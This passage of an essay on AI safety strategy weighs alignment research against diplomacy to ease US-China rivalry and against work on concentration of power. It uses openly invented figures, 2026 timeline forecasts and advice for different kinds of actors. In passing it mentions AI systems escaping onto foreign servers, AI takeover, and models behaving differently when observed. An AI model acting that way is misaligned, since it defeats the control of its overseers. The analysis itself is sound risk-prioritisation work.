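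Sharing safety methods is worthwhile even for a country that expects to win the race. In most of these models only the winner can cause a disaster, but Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider a race in which both sides run risky tests. In that race, the more the overall danger depends on the loser, the less safety each side chooses. If a Chinese system could escape and spread to American servers, American companies would benefit if Chinese developers knew how to contain it.

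Governments should make larger concessions in small, matching steps that either side can reverse. If computing power is part of a bargain, the United States could offer access by the month and renew it only after an agreed inspection. An agreement that gives officials new powers should have a published text and an expiry date, and other countries should have a say in it. Domestic rules on testing and military AI shouldn't wait for the talks, because each country would still need them if the other government broke the agreement.

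## A worked comparison, and how the answer changes with who is choosing

The inequality can include a chance of doing harm as a negative number, alongside the hoped-for benefits. The figures in this comparison are invented, because nobody has measured most of these quantities, but working through them shows which ones change the answer.

A funder puts the risk of catastrophe at 5% from misalignment, 2% from misuse and 3% from concentration of power. The funder thinks that easing rivalry as far as anyone realistically could would remove 0.3 of the misalignment risk and 0.2 of the misuse risk, but would make concentration of power a tenth more likely, so that share is −0.1. In percentage points, the full drop in rivalry would reduce total risk by

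(0.3 × 5) + (0.2 × 2) − (0.1 × 3) = 1.6

### Three programmes at the same price

An alignment programme would remove 0.5% of the 5-point misalignment risk, but competition would cancel a fifth of that gain, leaving a reduction of 0.02 points (0.8 × 0.5% × 5). The attainable drop from easing rivalry is 1.6 points, so a rivalry programme of equal cost would have to achieve 1.25% of that drop to match the alignment programme (0.02 / 1.6). A programme against concentration of power would remove 0.5% of the risk it targets and lose none of the gain to competition. That is a reduction of 0.015 points, which the rivalry programme would match by achieving about 0.94% of the attainable drop.

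The available rivalry programme has a 60% chance of achieving 3% of the drop and a 40% chance of making rivalry worse by 2%. On average it achieves 1.0% of the drop and removes 0.016 points. That is less than the alignment programme removes, and slightly more than the programme against concentration of power does.

The funder now changes one number from −0.1 to +0.1, because calmer relations might take away an excuse for secret projects and so make concentration of power a tenth less likely. The full drop is then worth 2.2 points, and the threshold for matching alignment falls to 0.91%. The rivalry programme removes 0.022 points and beats alignment research, although nothing about the talks or the research has changed.

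### Which numbers decide the ranking

Starting from the original figures, each row below changes one number until the rivalry programme ties with the alignment programme.

| Input | Value used | Value that produces a tie |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the rivalry programme succeeds | 60% | 65% |
| Rise in rivalry if it backfires | 2% | 1.4% |
| Share of misalignment risk that easing rivalry would remove | 0.3 | 0.38 |
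| Share of misuse risk | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Share of concentration risk | −0.1 | 0.03 |
| Misalignment risk that the alignment programme removes | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Part of that gain lost to competition | 20% | 36% |
| Size of the misalignment risk | 5% | 1% |

Nobody can tell a 60% chance of diplomatic success from a 65% chance. By contrast, the misalignment risk would have to be five times smaller to produce a tie, because it appears on both sides of the inequality. It matters least to this choice, even though it is the most disputed number in the table.

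The size of the concentration risk can matter more. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) includes two researchers' guesses at the chance that fewer than 20 people end up controlling almost all the world's resources, assuming AI doesn't take over. The guesses range from about 14% to 25%, depending on when AI research becomes fully automated. If the funder used 20% instead of 3% and kept the share at −0.1, the full drop in rivalry would be worth −0.1 points, a slight harm. With the share at +0.1, the rivalry programme would remove 0.039 points, but the programme against concentration would remove 0.1.

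These figures also favour diplomacy, because they assume that the money that removes 0.5% of misalignment risk would, on average, achieve 1% of the attainable drop in rivalry. If easing rivalry over AI were at least ten times harder than direct work, as 80,000 Hours guesses preventing war is, the programme would achieve at most 0.05% of that drop and remove at most 0.0008 points of risk, a 25th of what alignment work would remove. Changing the sign of the concentration share would raise this only to 0.0011. The sign therefore affects the ranking only when the two programmes are already close, so a funder should estimate q before the sign.

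### One year, three years or ten

A programme is useful only if its results arrive in time. METR's best-known evidence on timing is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes successfully 50% of the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026) report that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months and that public models now reach up to 27 hours. If the trend continued, the horizon would be nearly seven working weeks in November 2027 and about 14 working years in November 2029.

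The trend itself seems fairly solid. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long each task takes people and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. The horizons could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3, but at the current pace that shifts the dates by only about four months.

The trend is a less certain guide to ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's trend with internal data from OpenAI and Google, and finds the estimates 33 and 41 times too long. At 3.6 months per doubling, that is a lag of about a year and a half, and Naam thinks the gap is growing. Models are also weaker at judgement. METR asked them to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time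 Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Even so, some forecasts have become much shorter. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now think AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. In August, even the one who expected it soonest gave it only even odds of arriving before 2029. Their main reason is METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic. They attribute a factor of 1.7 to AI, and even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of AI contributing that much by November.

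Outsiders can't check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Davidson's *Updates from METR report* (2026) treats the assessment as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then accelerate all the way to superintelligence, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow it down. The forecasts in Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) differ. The researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within six to 12 months, while many others are sceptical.

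Forecasters can also overcorrect. In January, Ajeya Cotra predicted a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of 2026. By March a new model had reached roughly 12 hours, and Cotra called the prediction much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). METR's November figure of 27 hours comes from a new and harder set of tasks, but it is close to the January prediction.

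Work that pays off within a year has to rely on people, models and contacts that already exist. Examples are testing whether current models behave differently when observed, paying maintainers to fix software, and drafting an incident protocol for negotiators who have already agreed to have one. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, argues that most nontechnical people in AI safety are doing nothing likely to pay off in the next six to 12 months. Jurkovic wants them to press AI companies or California's government for a pause or a sharp slowdown, and to lobby in Washington if there is a major incident, none of which requires China's consent.

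Three years is long enough to pass a law on military AI, train new researchers or build prototypes of verification equipment. An existing dialogue with good access to officials might also help produce a rule in that time. A new dialogue probably needs longer, as the Cold War talks on missile defence did. Forethought also lists building a strong AI safety field in China as a project for longer timelines, because it would take years and because China's attitude will matter more if the decisive period comes later.

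A funder can account for timing by multiplying each programme's benefit by the chance that it arrives before the decisive developments. Suppose the alignment programme takes one year and the rivalry programme three. If a funder sees a 60% chance that more than one year remains and a 30% chance that more than three do, alignment removes 0.012 points and easing rivalry removes 0.0048, or 0.0066 if its effect on concentration of power is favourable. A funder who expects the decisive years in the 2030s might use 95% and 90% instead. Alignment then removes 0.019 points and easing rivalry either 0.0144 or 0.0198, so the better choice again depends on whether easing rivalry has a favourable effect on concentration of power.

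This calculation treats late work as worthless, which undervalues research. *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that even a very incomplete research agenda can guide the AI systems that take over alignment work. Half-finished diplomacy is harder to hand over to an AI system, which can complete a draft treaty but can't supply the trust between two governments. A comment on *broad timelines* adds that work aimed at short timelines usually stays useful if AI takes longer, while work aimed at long timelines is less useful if AI comes soon. Both points favour direct work when the timing is uncertain.

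### The diplomat

With the original figures, someone who is 25% better at easing rivalry than at alignment should be indifferent between the two. Many diplomats easily exceed that threshold, and even the two- or threefold advantage that 80,000 Hours asks for. A person who has spent ten years negotiating with Chinese officials might be 50 times more useful in those talks than in a machine-learning lab.

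Such a person can also raise the chance of success, the number to which the ranking is most sensitive. An increase from 60% to 65% is enough for a tie, and a good negotiator might achieve it by noticing that a planned disclosure would alarm the other side. 80,000 Hours thinks people in foreign policy do most good by improving decisions case by case, and says that people who understand both geopolitics and advanced AI are "sorely needed". A diplomat who expects powerful AI soon should therefore learn how developers test models and ask to join the existing talks, and leave founding a new institution to someone who expects powerful AI later.

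### The machine-learning researcher

Most machine-learning researchers should do direct work, because they can start now and would need years to gain influence in diplomacy. For work on preventing an AI takeover, Forethought advises people with the right skills and contacts to concentrate on short timelines. It estimates that avoiding a takeover is worth 30–50% more if AI research becomes fully automated in 2035 than if it happens in 2027, but thinks these people can plausibly reduce the risk by enough more in the 2027 case to outweigh that difference. Forethought calls its note rough and says its estimates might have been different on another day.

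Choosing a problem within alignment may matter as much as choosing the field. AI is improving fastest at tasks with checkable answers, so a researcher who spends a year on routine engineering may finish just as a model becomes able to do the same work overnight. Designing evaluations is a better choice for now, because models did it badly for METR. Jurkovic wants outside researchers to measure how far AI has automated AI research and to investigate incidents inside companies, while some people keep working on alignment and control.

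A few researchers could do more for relations between the two countries than most diplomats could. For example, someone who can tell from a chip's activity whether it is training a model could help make an agreement verifiable.

### The foundation

Foundations can hire other people's skills, so personal fit matters less to them than the quality of the proposals they receive. They also have more reason to plan for later dates. Forethought notes that tens of billions of dollars would be hard to spend effectively before the end of 2027, and suggests that funders trying to prevent an AI takeover concentrate on timelines closer to 2035. But Forethought deliberately leaves out how likely each date is. If a foundation has concluded from November's forecasts that 2027 is twice as likely as 2035, that difference in likelihood outweighs a 30–50% difference in value.

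Much of the money for AI safety also comes from people whose wealth depends on AI companies. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely those companies are to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One person consulted reported an estimate of 10% from Claude, but would have guessed higher. A crash would probably mean slower AI progress, which would give diplomacy more time just as its donors ran short of money. A foundation that wants a dialogue to last ten years could protect it by paying several years' costs in advance or keeping the money in assets that don't depend on AI.

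### The AI company

A company can decide how much of each safety gain it gives up to move faster. If every developer kept the whole gain, the alignment programme would remove 0.025 points instead of 0.02, with no extra research. One company can recover only its own share of the difference, but it doesn't need anyone's permission. It can also give outside testers the access and staff time they need, which no foundation can buy without the company's consent.

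Pausing is a larger step that could also affect rivalry. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes that a company stop its research on more capable models, move the staff to alignment and products, and resume if nobody follows. The company could define the pause to suit its own teams, which is much easier than agreeing on a definition with competitors. Irving admits that a conditional promise would require the company to judge from ambiguous evidence whether others were responding, and that companies seldom act on such evidence.

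Lifland wants the United States to pause as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try hard to negotiate a slowdown. If that failed because China was determined to race, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing to China. A company can carry out only the pause, since it has no authority to negotiate for its government. It should probably give priority to fixing its own models, because hardly anyone else can, and lend technical staff to the official talks when the government asks.

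### When a mixture is better

Returns usually fall as a field gains programmes, so a funder who can afford several may do more good by splitting the money between fields than by putting it all into the best one. Suppose a foundation can afford four programmes, and each extra one in the same field achieves 70% as much as the one before. Four alignment programmes would remove about 0.051 points. A mix of two alignment programmes, one on rivalry and one against concentration of power would remove 0.065. A donor who can afford only one programme should still choose alignment.

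Uncertainty alone is a poor reason to split the money. If −0.1 and +0.1 are equally likely for concentration of power, the average share is zero and the rivalry programme removes 0.019 points, still less than the alignment programme. It may still be worth paying for information first, because a study that showed which value is right would let the funder choose the better programme in either case. That would raise the average result from 0.020 to 0.021 points, so the study is worth at most 5% of the cost of a programme.

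Knowing whether the talks would succeed or backfire would be worth much more. The funder would pay for them in the 60% of cases where they remove 0.048 points and choose alignment in the rest, removing 0.037 points on average. The gain from knowing is worth about 84% of a programme's cost. Nobody can know this in advance, but a small first stage, followed by interviews with officials on both sides, might provide part of the answer.

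People can't split their work as easily as funders can split a budget, so a movement usually gets a mix of work by having each person specialise. One guest interviewed by Wiblin recommends that people specialise in different timelines, and thinks it is fine to work towards one date as long as you don't treat it as certain.

### Common errors

- Counting only success. A funder who forgot that talks can fail would credit the rivalry programme with 0.048 points, three times its real average.
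- Discounting slow diplomacy because AI may come soon, but not slow legislation or slow alignment research.
- Assuming that a model which can finish a 27-hour programming task can also judge what a Chinese vice minister will accept.
- Treating one person's good fit as evidence about a whole field. A diplomat may be right to stay in diplomacy while a foundation is right to fund alignment.
- Reading a ranking into small differences. Nobody can estimate these inputs well enough to tell 0.016 points from 0.015.
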